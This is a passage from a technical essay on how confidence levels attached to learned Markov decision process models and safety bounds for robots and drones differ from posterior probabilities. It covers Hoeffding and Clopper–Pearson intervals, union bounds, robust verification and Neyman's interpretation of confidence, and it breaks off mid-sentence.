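# Misreading confidence statements about learned dynamics as probabilities that the model is correct

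## Learned transition models and the confidence sets built around them

Suppose a robot slips in 6 of 200 moves, and an engineer calculates "with 95% confidence" that its slip rate lies between 0 and 12.6%. This means that if the engineer repeated the experiment and calculation many times with fresh data from the same robot, the method would produce a range containing the true rate in at least 95% of the repetitions. That alone does not establish a 95% probability that the true rate lies between 0 and 12.6%. The distinction matters because engineers build such ranges into mathematical models of robots, drones and other automated systems, prove safety properties of the models, and then attach the phrase "with confidence 1−δ" to the result.

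### Markov decision processes

The usual model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (such as a robot's possible positions), a set of actions (such as the moves it can make) and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. These transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. Once a policy is chosen, the transition probabilities determine how likely each possible run of the system is. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Bellman developed the theory and Howard and Puterman consolidated it.

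Classical analysis assumes that the true transition probabilities, written P* from here on, are known. The tutorial survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes this requirement as often prohibitive in practice. Engineers mostly have to estimate the probabilities from a record D of observed transitions, so they are uncertain about the probabilities as well as about which transition will occur next. Similarly, a coin toss is unpredictable even when the coin's bias is known. An unknown bias adds uncertainty about the odds, and only this added uncertainty shrinks with more tosses.

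The estimated probability of a transition is the number of times an action in some state led to a given next state, divided by the number of times the system took that action in that state. The robot's estimated slip probability is 6/200, or 0.03. Because the next state depends only on the current state and action, each repetition of the same action in the same state counts as an independent trial, even if the repetitions come from different runs.

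Basing a safety argument on single estimates of transition probabilities is risky, because small errors can change which policy looks best and can accumulate over many steps. The common remedy is an interval Markov decision process, which gives each transition probability a lower and an upper limit instead of one value. It represents a family of ordinary Markov decision processes, one for every choice of probabilities within the limits that sum to one for each state and action. The tutorial by Suilen and colleagues traces the idea back at least to interval Markov chains in formal verification and to "bounded-parameter" decision processes in artificial intelligence. When a procedure with a stated coverage computes the limits from data, the family is a confidence set, C(D).

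### From counts to a confidence set

The textbook construction rests on an inequality that Hoeffding published in 1963. It limits how often an observed frequency strays far from the true probability. In N independent trials, the frequency misses the true probability by h or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2Nh²). Set this limit equal to the error rate δ that one is prepared to accept, solve for h, and the result is the half-width of the interval:

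h = √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) )

For the robot, N is 200 and δ is 0.05, so the interval's half-width is √(ln 40 / 400), or about 0.096. Around the estimate of 0.03, the interval would run from −0.066 to 0.126, but a probability can't be negative, so it becomes [0, 0.126].

Real models have more than one unknown transition. Suppose the robot can drive north, south, east or west, each direction has its own slip rate, and the engineer has recorded 200 moves in each direction, with 6 slips per direction. (The probability of a successful move needs no separate interval because it is one minus the slip rate.) Four intervals with an error rate of 5% each could have a combined error rate of up to 20%, because the confidence set excludes P* if any interval excludes the true slip rate for its direction. So the engineer divides δ by the number of unknown transitions and computes each interval with an error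 rate of 0.05/4 = 0.0125. The half-width grows to 0.113, and each interval widens from [0, 0.126] to [0, 0.143].

The division is justified by the union bound, which is the rule that the chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their separate chances, whether or not the events are independent. Here that sum is 4 × 0.0125, the original 0.05. The procedure therefore yields a set containing P* with probability at least 1−δ, where the probability is over the datasets that sampling might have produced. The literature calls such guarantees "probably approximately correct", or PAC, after Valiant's theory of learning.

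Intervals widen slowly as a model grows, because their half-width depends on the number of transitions only through a logarithm. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, analyse a drone model with 14.9 million transitions. Dividing δ = 0.05 among that many unknown transitions, with 200 observations for each, would give a half-width of 0.225, a little over twice the figure for a single transition. Collecting 200 observations for every transition is the larger difficulty. If the data contain no example of an action in a given state, the interval for each of its transitions is [0, 1].

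An auditor should check that the error rate is divided among the unknown transitions, as Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) correctly do in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, give the Hoeffding construction for learned models and call the resulting guarantee standard, but their formula as printed divides the half-width instead. Taken literally, it would shrink the robot's half-width from 0.096 to 0.024 when the number of unknown transitions goes from one to four. With 200 observations, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees nothing at a half-width of 0.024.

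### Present practice

Hoeffding's inequality is easy to apply, but it gives wider intervals than necessary because it ignores the fact that frequencies near 0 or 1 fluctuate less than those near one half. For 6 slips in 200 at δ = 0.05, the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution, is about [0.011, 0.064]. Its upper limit is about half the Hoeffding limit for the same data. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, call the Hoeffding bound overly conservative, and much recent work instead uses intervals designed for binomial counts.

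Knowing that some transitions share a cause can tighten the intervals further. If the robot's slip rate is the same in all four directions, the engineer can pool the counts into 24 slips in 800 moves. Only one unknown remains, so it receives the whole of δ, and the Hoeffding interval tightens from [0, 0.143] to [0, 0.078]. Pooling requires identical probabilities. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) handles the more general case in which the probabilities are different functions of the same few unknowns. Its example is a Mars rover that receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels. The probability of successful communication at each position is a weighted sum of the two channel reliabilities, with known weights that vary by position. An interval for any one position therefore restricts the reliabilities, and the method keeps only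 the pairs that satisfy all the restrictions.

On a rover benchmark with about a million transitions, six shared parameters and 100,000 simulated runs, intervals with pooled counts bounded the success probability of the best policy only to [0, 0.797]. Accounting for the shared structure narrowed this to [0.488, 0.515] with the same data. Both results have a confidence level of 0.999, so the level alone does not show how informative a set is.

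The method can also produce an empty region, when no combination of parameters satisfies all the restrictions. If the assumed structure is right, this happens for at most a share δ of datasets. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore treat an empty region as evidence against the structure and fall back on the plain intervals. An empty region cannot contain the true values, even though it came from a procedure with confidence level 0.999.

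A harder problem arises when data collection continues until the answer looks good enough. Many tools repeatedly sample transitions, infer intervals and solve the model, collecting more data if the bounds are too wide. Kueffner and colleagues found that most earlier work uses the full δ in every round, which invalidates the proofs. The Hoeffding interval is valid for a sample size chosen in advance, but in these tools the stopping time depends on the data. For some fixed-sample intervals, there are stopping rules under which the final interval excludes the true value with probability one. One sound fix is to divide δ among the rounds as well as among the transitions. Kueffner and colleagues instead use confidence sequences, which are sequences of intervals with a guarantee that covers all sample sizes simultaneously. Their method needed on average a fiftieth of the samples required by the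 previous best tool.

### Robust verification and the failure bound

Once the set is built, a program called a model checker performs robust verification, which means proving a safety property for every model in the set. The best-known checkers in this field are PRISM and Storm. In practice, a checker verifies the property by finding the worst model in the set. The literature describes this search as a game against an opponent called "nature", which picks the transition probabilities within their limits to do the most harm.

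For an interval model, the worst-case probabilities at each step are easy to compute. The checker first gives each possible next state its lower limit. It then hands out the remaining probability, starting with the most dangerous state and raising each state's probability up to its upper limit until nothing is left. In the robot's case, a slip gets 0.126 and a successful move gets the remaining 0.874. The checker repeats this calculation backwards through the model, with the policy choosing the safest action at each step. The result is the verified failure bound, β, which is the highest probability of an unsafe run that any model in the set allows.

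Suppose the robot must make three moves beside a stairwell and any slip ends in a fall. With a slip rate of 0.126, the probability of a fall is 1 − 0.874³, so β is 0.33. With the estimated slip rate of 0.03, the probability would have been 0.09. The table shows how β changes with the data and with δ, using Hoeffding intervals throughout.

| Slips / moves | Error rate for the interval | Half-width | Interval for the slip rate | β for three moves |
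|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 / 200 | 0.05 | 0.096 | [0, 0.126] | 0.33 |
| 6 / 200 | 0.0125 (0.05 shared among four) | 0.113 | [0, 0.143] | 0.37 |
| 6 / 200 | 0.001 | 0.138 | [0, 0.168] | 0.42 |
| 600 / 20,000 | 0.05 | 0.0096 | [0.020, 0.040] | 0.11 |

β and δ are easy to confuse because smaller is better for both. β bounds the fraction of the robot's runs that end in a fall, which is at most 33% in every model in the set. δ bounds the fraction of datasets for which the procedure produces a set that misses P*, which is at most 5%. If the set in hand misses P*, β may not hold for the real robot. Collecting a hundred times as many observations cut β from 0.33 to 0.11 but did not change δ, which the engineer chooses before looking at the data. For a fixed dataset, choosing a smaller δ widens the intervals and increases β.

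An interval that begins at zero, such as [0, 0.126], leaves open whether the transition can occur at all. This is harmless for the stairwell, because the worst case uses the upper end, but it affects what a checker can prove about properties without a time limit, such as "the robot keeps returning to its charger forever". The worst case may then exclude a transition the property depends on. Bahmani and colleagues show that models without such intervals can be checked with much the same automata as ordinary decision processes, while models with them need heavier methods from game theory. Engineers who know that a transition is possible often replace the zero with a tiny positive number.

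### Prior, posterior and credible set

A Bayesian analysis of the same data starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible dynamics that expresses what someone believes before seeing any data. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the observed transitions to give the posterior, the updated distribution. A credible set contains P* with a stated posterior probability. An engineer with a prior over slip rates can therefore calculate a 95% credible range and correctly say that, given the prior, the true rate lies in it with probability 95%. Using the same 6 slips, a colleague with a different prior may get a different range.

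Engineering work on learned models also uses priors, though not always as full distributions. As an alternative to Hoeffding intervals, Suilen and colleagues (2022) start with a prior interval for each transition and a range for how many observations that interval counts as. New data usually narrow the interval but can widen it when they conflict with the prior, which is useful if the environment changes. For the same data, these intervals tend to be tighter than Hoeffding intervals, but they lack the Hoeffding intervals' coverage guarantee. The Hoeffding construction uses no prior, so it assigns no probability to any particular slip rate.

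## What varies and what is held fixed in a confidence statement

A Hoeffding interval and a credible interval can both carry the figure 95%, and in both cases the figure is a probability that the interval contains the true slip rate. The two probabilities differ in what is random:

Coverage = Pr over D of [ P* ∈ C(D) ], given P*

Posterior probability = Pr over P* of [ P* ∈ C(D) ], given D

Both formulas have the same event in brackets, that P* lies in the set. In the coverage formula the true dynamics stay fixed and the dataset varies, while in the posterior formula the dataset stays fixed at the 6 slips on record and the dynamics vary over everything the prior allows. Petrik and Russell (2019) draw this contrast for transition probabilities in *Beyond Confidence Regions*. In the Bayesian approach, P* is random and the guarantee is conditional on the data, whereas in the frequentist approach,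 which treats probability as long-run frequency, the data are random and the guarantee is conditional on P*.

A single grid can show both numbers. It has a row for each possible slip rate and a column for each possible count of slips, from 0 to 200. Each cell contains the probability of that count at that slip rate, and is shaded if the interval computed from that count contains that slip rate. Every row adds up to one because some count must occur. The coverage at a slip rate of 0.03 is the sum of the shaded cells in the 0.03 row, and a confidence level of 0.95 means that the shaded cells in every row add up to at least 0.95.

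An engineer who has counted 6 slips reads the column for 6. Each entry is the probability of counting 6 slips if that row's slip rate were the true one. The entries are not probabilities of slip rates, and they need not add up to one. Converting them into probabilities of slip rates requires a prior, which gives each row a weight. The Hoeffding construction does not use one.

### Neyman's answer

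Jerzy Neyman worked out the theory of confidence intervals in the 1930s. In his main paper on the subject, from 1937, he first considered requiring that, given the sample, the unknown quantity lie between the calculated limits with a probability of, say, 0.99. Most users would like to have this condition, but he dropped it because he regarded the unknown quantity as a constant. If the calculated limits are 1 and 2, a constant either lies between them or it doesn't, so on his definition of probability the answer could only be zero or one. The limits vary from sample to sample, so Neyman instead required that they enclose the constant with the stated probability, whatever its value.

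Neyman then asked whether that probability still applies after the sample is drawn and the limits are calculated. His answer was "obviously in the negative". *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2016) quotes this passage against modern textbooks. Neyman compared the statistician to the organiser of a game of chance who wins with the same probability however the gamblers bet. Seeing where the roulette ball stopped does not help the organiser guess what the bets were. In the robot example, the slip rate corresponds to the bet and the dataset to where the ball stopped.

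The user of a confidence interval follows a rule, which is to collect the data, calculate the limits, and state that the unknown quantity lies between them. In the long run, such statements will be right at least as often as the confidence level requires. The long run can include different robots. An engineer who applies a 95% procedure to a thousand machines, each with its own P*, can expect to be right about at least 950 of them, if the procedure's assumptions hold every time. Neyman insisted in 1941 that the user decides to behave as if the interval contained the true value, and that this involves no belief about any particular interval.

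Neyman acknowledged that his zero-or-one argument depends on his definition of probability. In Harold Jeffreys's rival theory, background knowledge can give an unknown constant any probability between zero and one. People also hold credences about settled facts, such as how a coin has landed under someone's hand. Neyman's argument therefore leaves open whether it is meaningful to hold a 95% credence that the robot's slip rate lies in [0, 0.126], but it shows that the coverage guarantee does not supply that credence. For example, Morey and colleagues describe a valid 50% procedure in which each interval, once computed, is either certain to contain the truth or certain to miss it.

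The statistician Arthur Bowley raised this difficulty in 1934, when he discussed Neyman's first presentation of the idea. He wondered whether the confidence was a "confidence trick". He said people need the chance that the quantity lies within these particular limits, and that to get it they must judge how likely its possible values were to begin with, which in the grid means putting weights on the rows.

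### A published sentence with two readings

Papers on learned dynamics rarely write out the conditional part of the formula. In a typical proposition about their Hoeffding intervals, Suilen and colleagues state that the true decision process lies within the learned interval model "with probability greater or equal to 1−γ", where γ is their letter for the error rate δ. This is a statement about coverage if "the learned interval model" means whatever model the procedure will produce, but it gives a posterior probability if the phrase means a particular model already computed, with its limits filled in.

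The rest of the paper shows that the proposition is a coverage statement, and as such it is correct for the standard construction. The problem statement assumes an "unknown but fixed" decision process, so only the data vary. The proof directly applies Hoeffding's inequality, which also treats the true probability as fixed.

Suilen and colleagues divide the half-width where they should divide the error rate. They also centre the intervals on maximum a-posteriori estimates, the most probable values given a prior and the data. With a flat prior these equal the observed frequencies, but with the prior from their experiments, 6 slips in 200 moves would give an estimate of about 0.07 instead of 0.03. Hoeffding's inequality applies to intervals centred on the observed frequency, so an interval centred on 0.07 would need a separate justification. Using these estimates, and presenting the construction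 under the heading "Bayesian Learning", also encourages readers to mistake the confidence level for a posterior probability.

One clause is enough to make clear which quantity is random and which is fixed. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, also write that a set contains the truth "with a given (high) probability", but they add that the probability refers to the process generating the noise in the data, and that the truth is "just some deterministic function". Other authors use notation. Petrik and Russell write the random quantity as a subscript on the probability sign and the fixed one after a vertical bar.

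Even so, Petrik and Russell's paper mixes the two meanings. They want a lower limit on a policy's return, the total reward that it earns. They define such a limit as "safe" if it holds with probability at least 1−δ given the data, which is a posterior probability. For Hoeffding sets, they prove that the limit holds with probability at least 1−δ over datasets, given P*, and then call the result a safe estimate. This does not follow from their definition, because the calculation uses no prior. It would follow only if "safe" referred to coverage in that theorem. For their credible sets, they prove the same inequality with the probability taken over P*, given the data, so the result is safe as they define it. They also illustrate both kinds of set side by side under the single label "90%-confidence".

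### The words "at least"

Neyman required the coverage to equal the stated level. Under the modern definition, it only has to be at least that high, as Morey and colleagues mention in a footnote. They treat the difference as irrelevant to their argument, but for learned dynamics the coverage can far exceed the stated level.

Suppose the robot's true slip rate is 0.03. The Hoeffding interval extends 0.096 to either side of the observed frequency, so it misses 0.03 only if the frequency exceeds 0.126. That requires at least 26 slips in 200 moves, when the average is 6, and would happen in about one dataset in two billion. The actual coverage of the procedure labeled 95% is therefore about 99.99999995%. Even at a slip rate of one half, where frequencies fluctuate most, its coverage is about 99.4%.

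The Clopper–Pearson interval has coverage closer to its stated confidence level. If the true slip rate is 0.03, the interval misses it when the robot slips at most once or at least 12 times, so the coverage is 96.5%. Two procedures with the same stated confidence level and the same data can therefore miss the true rate with probabilities of one in 29 and one in two billion. The union bound makes the procedure still more conservative when the model has several unknown transitions.

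So 0.95 is only a lower bound on the procedure's real success rate, and it is a mistake to read it as the probability that the set contains P*. Using the real success rate instead would not help, because that rate depends on P*, which the engineer does not know, and it is still a total along a row of the grid, while the question concerns a column.

### Two probabilities in one guarantee

Safety results usually contain two probabilities, one inside the other. For the robot beside the stairwell, the full guarantee is

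Pr over D of [ Pr over runs of (no fall) ≥ 1−β ] ≥ 1−δ

The inner probability averages over runs of the real robot, with P*, the dataset and the policy all fixed. At a true slip rate of 0.03, the robot completes its three moves without a fall in 91% of runs. The verified failure bound of 0.33 requires at least 67%, so the inner statement is true for this dataset, and its truth is not random once the dataset is fixed. The outer probability averages over the datasets the engineer might have collected.

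β would differ in those other datasets: 3 slips in 200 moves would have given 0.30, and 10 slips 0.38. What δ limits is how often the procedure yields a bound that the real robot exceeds, whatever that bound happens to be. It does not limit the probability that this robot's chance of falling is above 0.33.

*Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (Mestres, Werner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "single" from "double" probability guarantees. Its controllers keep a four-legged robot inside a corridor while random disturbances push it sideways. When engineers know enough about the distribution of the disturbances, such as certain averages and variances, the guarantee needs only one probability, over the disturbances during a run. When they have only samples, it needs a second, outer probability, over the samples they might have drawn.

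In the simulation, the controller had to meet a safety condition at each of 20 steps with probability at least 0.9, at a confidence level of 0.99 per step. Over the whole run, the guaranteed probability of safety falls to 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, and the confidence level falls to 1 − 20 × 0.01, or 0.8, by the union bound. So at least 80% of datasets yield a controller that keeps the robot in the corridor for all 20 steps in at least 12% of runs. Shortening this to "safe with 80% confidence" omits the 12%.

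Mestres and colleagues then simulated 400 runs with each method. Far fewer runs left the corridor than the 88% the guarantee allows, and they suggest their conditions may be conservative. However, they describe one dataset for each sampling method, and repeated runs with one dataset test only the inner layer. Testing the outer layer would require many fresh datasets and a new controller from each. The same limitation applies to their trial on a real robot, which successfully crossed a slanted, slippery ramp in four of five attempts.

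The same letter can refer to different layers in different papers. Mestres and colleagues use δ for the inner failure rate and β for the outer one, the reverse of the usage here. *Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2022) also uses β for the outer error rate, but its main theorem shows only one probability sign. The inner probability is represented by the symbol V, defined as the probability that the system reaches its goal without entering an unsafe state.

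One example is a drone in random wind whose mass could be anything from 0.75 to 1.25 kg. The method samples the random disturbances and builds an interval Markov decision process from the samples. The lower and upper limits of each interval each have an error rate of β. A model with L regions of space and M actions has at most LM distinct intervals, so the union bound gives the whole model a confidence level of 1 − 2βLM.

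The drone's mass is not a random variable in either probability. Badings and colleagues have no distribution for it, so they require the safety bound to hold for every mass in the range. When they ignored the uncertainty and built the model for a mass of 1 kg, the calculated bound was too optimistic for 6% of starting states with masses at the ends of the range. The bound held for every starting state once they required it to cover the full range of masses. A reader who sees only the confidence level would not learn that the mass was treated this way, or that the guarantee does not cover a 2 kg drone.

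### Gaussian-process bands

Drones and vehicles move through continuous space, where engineers can't always count transitions between a limited number of states. They often learn an unknown function instead, such as a drone's sideways drift at each speed. A common tool is Gaussian-process regression. It starts from a prior over functions, which the engineer specifies through a kernel, a formula for how closely the function's values at two inputs are related. From noisy measurements, it produces an estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) at every input x. The engineer then draws a band of the form

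μ(x) ± multiplier × σ(x)

With a multiplier of 1.96, the band has a Bayesian meaning. Given the prior, the noise model and the measurements, the function's value at any one input lies in the band with posterior probability 95%. For robust control, Fiedler and colleagues argue, engineers need a frequentist band, which contains one fixed true function at all inputs simultaneously, with a stated probability over the measurement noise. One of their theorems gives the multiplier for such a band:

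B + R · √( ln det(K + λI) + 2 ln(1/δ) )

Here R measures the size of the noise, K is the matrix of kernel values between the measured inputs, I is the identity matrix, and λ is the larger of 1 and the noise variance assumed in the regression. B is an upper bound on the function's norm, which measures how large and irregular the function is by the kernel's standard.

Suppose for simplicity that an engineer takes all 200 measurements at the same input, where the kernel equals 1, and that B, R and λ are all 1. The determinant is then 201, and for δ = 0.05 the multiplier is about 4.4. If B is 3, the multiplier rises to 6.4. Both figures exceed 1.96, partly because the band has to cover every input and every sample size at once, and partly because there is no longer a prior to weight the possible functions, so the band has to work for every function whose norm is at most B.

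The two kinds of band have the same centre and the same shape, so readers cannot tell from a plot which one it shows. Some bands in the control literature are neither kind. Earlier rigorous multipliers, published in 2010 and 2017, were so large that control engineers commonly replaced them with a constant of their own choosing. Fiedler and colleagues point out that this loses every guarantee based on the theorems, including proofs of stability and of staying within safety limits. Someone who accepts the prior can still interpret such a band as a posterior statement about each input separately, but the control proofs require a frequentist bound.

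The theorem of Fiedler and colleagues has conditions that are hard to check. The engineer must know the limit B in advance, and Fiedler and colleagues note that it can be difficult to find a value that is large enough but not excessive. The theorem also assumes a correct kernel from the start, whereas engineers usually fit the kernel's settings to the measurements. Fiedler and colleagues do prove that the bounds weaken only gradually under certain errors in the kernel. An auditor reviewing a frequentist Gaussian-process band should therefore ask for the value of B and where it came from.

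The 2010 and 2017 multipliers use the maximum information gain, a worst-case quantity that does not depend on the measurements obtained. Fiedler and colleagues get smaller multipliers by calculating the determinant from the actual inputs, and they call the result an "a-posteriori" bound. The width of the band depends on the data, but the probability still ranges over the noise, so "a-posteriori" here does not refer to a posterior probability. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) gives an a-posteriori bound for an approximation of Gaussian-process regression that needs less computation, and recommends such bounds for control because engineers can refine them as new data arrive.

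### Recognising the type of guarantee

The scenario approach and Hoeffding's inequality are also common in safety work, and Mestres and colleagues use both. The scenario approach searches for a control input that works for every sampled disturbance, then bounds the probability that this input fails on a new one. The guarantee is nested, with an outer probability over the draw of the samples and an inner probability over the new disturbance. In the corridor simulation, the scenario approach used 113 samples and the Hoeffding method used 3,252 for the same per-step guarantee.

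Conformal prediction produces a set for the next outcome and gives no guarantee about P*. An engineer with 200 past prediction errors who wants a 95% guarantee sorts them by size and takes the 191st smallest as the margin around the next prediction. If the past cases and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the next outcome falls within the margin with probability at least 95%. This probability is an average over both the past errors and the next outcome. For these particular 200 errors, the success rate on new cases may be higher or lower.

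| Type of guarantee | What varies | What stays fixed | What the set or bound is about | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration bound, such as Hoeffding's | The dataset | P* | P* | Independent samples |
| Scenario approach | The sampled disturbances | Their distribution | The failure rate of the chosen control input | Independent samples |
| Conformal prediction | The past data and the next outcome | Their joint distribution | The next outcome | Exchangeable cases |
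| Bayesian posterior | P* | The dataset | P* | A prior |
| Gaussian-process band, frequentist | The measurement noise | The true function | The whole function | A norm limit B and a noise limit R |
| Gaussian-process band, Bayesian | The function | The measurements | The function's value at an input | A Gaussian-process prior and a noise model |

The type of confidence statement matters when someone combines error rates. Badings and colleagues take their lower limits from the scenario approach and their upper limits from Hoeffding's inequality. They can add the two error rates because in both cases the samples vary and the distribution behind them stays fixed. Suppose an engineer has a Hoeffding interval for one transition and a credible interval for another, each at 97.5%. The error rates still sum to 5%, but this guarantees neither 95% coverage for the pair nor a 95% posterior probability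 that both intervals contain their true values. It guarantees only that, before anyone has seen the data, the probability that both do is at least 95% when averaged over the prior and the data.

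## Judging whether the confidence level applies to the set obtained

An engineer has computed the interval [0, 0.126] from 6 slips in 200 moves, using a procedure with a 95% confidence level, and wants a credence q that this particular interval contains the true slip probability. Neyman held that his theory does not provide one. Other statisticians have argued that the engineer may use 0.95 if nothing in the data distinguishes this interval from the others the procedure could have produced. This condition matters because sets of learned transition models can violate it in ways that an auditor can check.

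### The case for using 0.95

Suppose a procedure with coverage of exactly 95% has produced intervals for a thousand robots. Someone picks one interval at random and offers a ticket that pays $1 if it contains the true slip rate. A fair price is 95 cents, because anyone who regularly sells such tickets for less or buys them for more will lose money in the long run. If the engineer knows nothing that sets this robot's interval apart from the other 999, 95 cents seems the natural price for it too.

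Philosophers call this step from a frequency in a class to a credence about one member "direct inference". A well-known version for objective chances is the Principal Principle, which David Lewis proposed in 1980. Under this principle, a person who knows that an event has chance x should have credence x in it, unless they have other evidence about the outcome. Before collecting data, the engineer can apply the principle directly, because the procedure has at least a 0.95 chance of yielding an interval that contains the true rate. Afterwards, the engineer also has the dataset, which may contain evidence about whether the procedure succeeded.

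The main difficulty for direct inference is the reference class problem, which John Venn recognised in the nineteenth century. Anything belongs to indefinitely many classes. The interval [0, 0.126] belongs to the class of all intervals from this procedure, but also to the class of intervals computed from fewer than ten slips, and the two classes may have different success rates. Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which one has reliable statistics. The narrowest class here, datasets with exactly 6 slips, has a success rate of 1 if the true slip rate is at most 0.126 and 0 if it is higher. The engineer doesn't know the slip rate, so she can't use this class and seems to be left with the wider one and its 95% success rate.

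In *Confidence as Forecast*, Lee (2026) makes the argument precise by scoring forecasts instead of pricing tickets. The forecaster announces a probability q that the interval contains the truth, and receives a penalty of (1−q)² if it does and q² if it doesn't. With coverage of exactly 95%, the average penalty is 0.0475 for always announcing 0.95, 0.05 for always announcing 1, and 0.95 for always announcing 0. No other constant forecast does as well as 0.95. Lee treats Neyman's rule of stating that the interval contains the truth as a forecast of 1, which scores slightly worse.

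*Either a Confidence Interval Covers, or It Doesn't (Or Does It?)* (Lee, 2026) argues against Neyman's zero-or-one argument with the example of a flu test that is positive for 75% of patients with flu and negative for 98% of those without it. If 10% of patients have flu, a patient who tests positive has an 81% probability of having it. Doctors use such figures even though the patient already either has flu or doesn't.

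The example works as an answer to that argument, but it also shows that the case for 0.95 is missing a prior. Averaged over all patients, the test gives the right result 95.7% of the time, yet only 81% of its positive results are right. If 1% of patients had flu, only 27% of positive results would be right. The average success rate corresponds to coverage, and getting from it to the 81% requires the share of patients who have flu, which acts as the prior. A similar exchange took place in the comments on Replication Index's *The Fallacy of Placing Confidence in Bayesian Salvation*, a polemical blog post defending confidence intervals. The blogger compared an interval to a pregnancy test that is right in 99.9% of cases, and a reader replied that if pregnancy were rare, a positive result from even an accurate test would often leave one unsure.

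The scoring argument also assumes that coverage equals the stated level. A conservative procedure such as Hoeffding's has coverage above that level, so a forecaster who always announced 0.95 would be too pessimistic. The best constant forecast is the actual coverage. At best, the argument supports 0.95 as a lower limit on q for such an interval.

### Confidence as epistemic probability

Tore Schweder and Nils Lid Hjort use a confidence distribution, which collects the intervals for all levels into one curve. For the robot, the engineer can compute the curve's value at a possible slip rate, such as 0.05, by adding the probability of more than 6 slips in 200 moves at that rate to half the probability of exactly 6. The result is 0.91, so the engineer has 91% confidence that the slip rate is below 0.05. Repeating this for every possible rate gives a curve that looks like a posterior, although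 nobody has chosen a prior. Schweder and Hjort call it epistemic probability, meaning a probability that expresses what someone knows about a fixed quantity.

Pawitan, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Epistemic confidence, the Dutch Book and relevant subsets*, share the aim but find it unclear what sort of probability this is, because the only established epistemic probability is Bayesian. *Confidence Distributions and Related Themes* (2026) accepts that several notions of probability may have to coexist and concedes that the epistemic one still needs a better axiomatic theory.

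A confidence distribution can't always be used like a posterior. Suppose a measurement is equally likely to fall anywhere between an unknown θ and θ + 1, and the reading is 1.9. The interval from 1.0 to 1.9 comes from a procedure with 90% coverage, so we have 90% confidence that θ lies in it and therefore has the whole-number part 1. But the rule "θ has the same whole-number part as the reading" is right 90% of the time if θ is 1.1 and 40% of the time if θ is 1.6, so the interval procedure's 90% coverage does not carry over to this rule.

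### The Fundamental Confidence Fallacy

Morey and colleagues reject the step from coverage to credence altogether, calling it the Fundamental Confidence Fallacy. The fallacy is to infer that, because a procedure has an X% probability of producing an interval that contains the true value, a particular observed interval also has an X% probability of containing it. Their simplest counterexample estimates the mean of a continuous population from two observations. If the first observation is larger than the second, the interval consists of all real numbers. Otherwise it is empty. The two orders are equally likely, so the procedure has 50% coverage, but no one who has seen the interval would assign a 50% probability to its containing the mean.

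Nobody would use that procedure, but their other example, the lost submarine, has a long history in statistics and involves procedures that statisticians have seriously proposed. A 10-metre submersible has lost contact with its support vessel, and rescuers have one chance to drop a line to the hatch, which is at the submersible's exact middle. Two bubbles rise from random points along its length, so each surfaces within 5 metres of the hatch. If the bubbles are a distance d apart, the hatch must lie within 5 − d/2 metres of their midpoint. Bubbles far apart therefore locate the hatch precisely, while bubbles close together leave a range of several metres.

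Every interval in the table is centred on the midpoint between the bubbles and comes from a procedure with 50% coverage. The interval that runs from one bubble to the other has this coverage because the bubbles surface on opposite sides of the hatch half the time.

| Procedure | Reach on each side of the midpoint | Success rate when d = 0.5 m | Success rate when d = 9 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling distribution of the midpoint | 1.46 m | 31% | 100% |
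| From bubble to bubble | d/2 | 5% | 100% |
| Bayesian, with every location equally likely beforehand | half of (5 − d/2) | 50% | 50% |

When the bubbles are d metres apart, their midpoint is equally likely to fall anywhere within 5 − d/2 metres of the hatch. With d = 0.5, that means within 4.75 metres. The bubble-to-bubble interval extends 0.25 metres to each side of the midpoint, so it contains the hatch in 0.25/4.75 of cases, or about 5%. Rescuers who gave it a 50% chance of containing the hatch would overestimate that chance almost tenfold.

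Knowing the interval and its confidence level is not enough to correct the mistake. One procedure takes the interval between the two bubbles and trims it to the hatch's possible locations whenever the bubbles are more than 5 metres apart. It gives [1, 1.5] both for bubbles at 1 and 1.5 metres along the search line and for bubbles at −3.5 and 6 metres. Intervals from bubbles as close together as the first pair contain the hatch 5% of the time, while the interval from the second pair certainly contains it. Someone given only the interval and its 50% confidence level can't tell which case applies.

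Nested intervals reveal another problem with reading the confidence level as a probability. For the bubbles at 1 and 1.5, the Bayesian procedure gives roughly [−1.1, 3.6], which contains [1, 1.5]. If each interval had exactly a 50% probability of containing the hatch, there would be no chance that the hatch lay in the larger interval but outside the smaller one, although that region is more than four metres long. The robot's Hoeffding interval [0, 0.126] and Clopper–Pearson interval [0.011, 0.064] are also nested, and both have a level of 95%. The contradiction doesn't arise for them only because 95% is a minimum, so the wider interval may have a higher probability.

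Those who replied to Morey and colleagues accept more of their argument than they dispute. A 2017 commentary partly strengthens the argument, but suggests that the distinction may make no practical difference when everyone assumes uninformative priors and uses the intervals only as ranges of values. Morey and colleagues note that the confidence interval for a normal mean is numerically the same as a Bayesian interval with an uninformative prior. Lee accepts that an interval containing all real numbers should get a forecast of 1. He also proves that if the success rate given some feature of the data is the same whatever the unknown quantity is, then that rate is the best forecast based on the feature. The distance between the bubbles is such a feature, so the forecast for the bubble-to-bubble interval is 5% when d is 0.5. Lee thus agrees with Morey and colleagues that 50% is the wrong number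 here, but they disagree about whether correcting it requires a prior.

### Relevant subsets

Ronald Fisher had the idea that a probability is meaningful only if no recognisable part of the data changes it, and Robert Buehler applied it to confidence intervals in 1959. A relevant subset is a recognisable class of datasets in which coverage differs from the stated level in one direction, by at least some fixed margin ε, whatever P* is. Either

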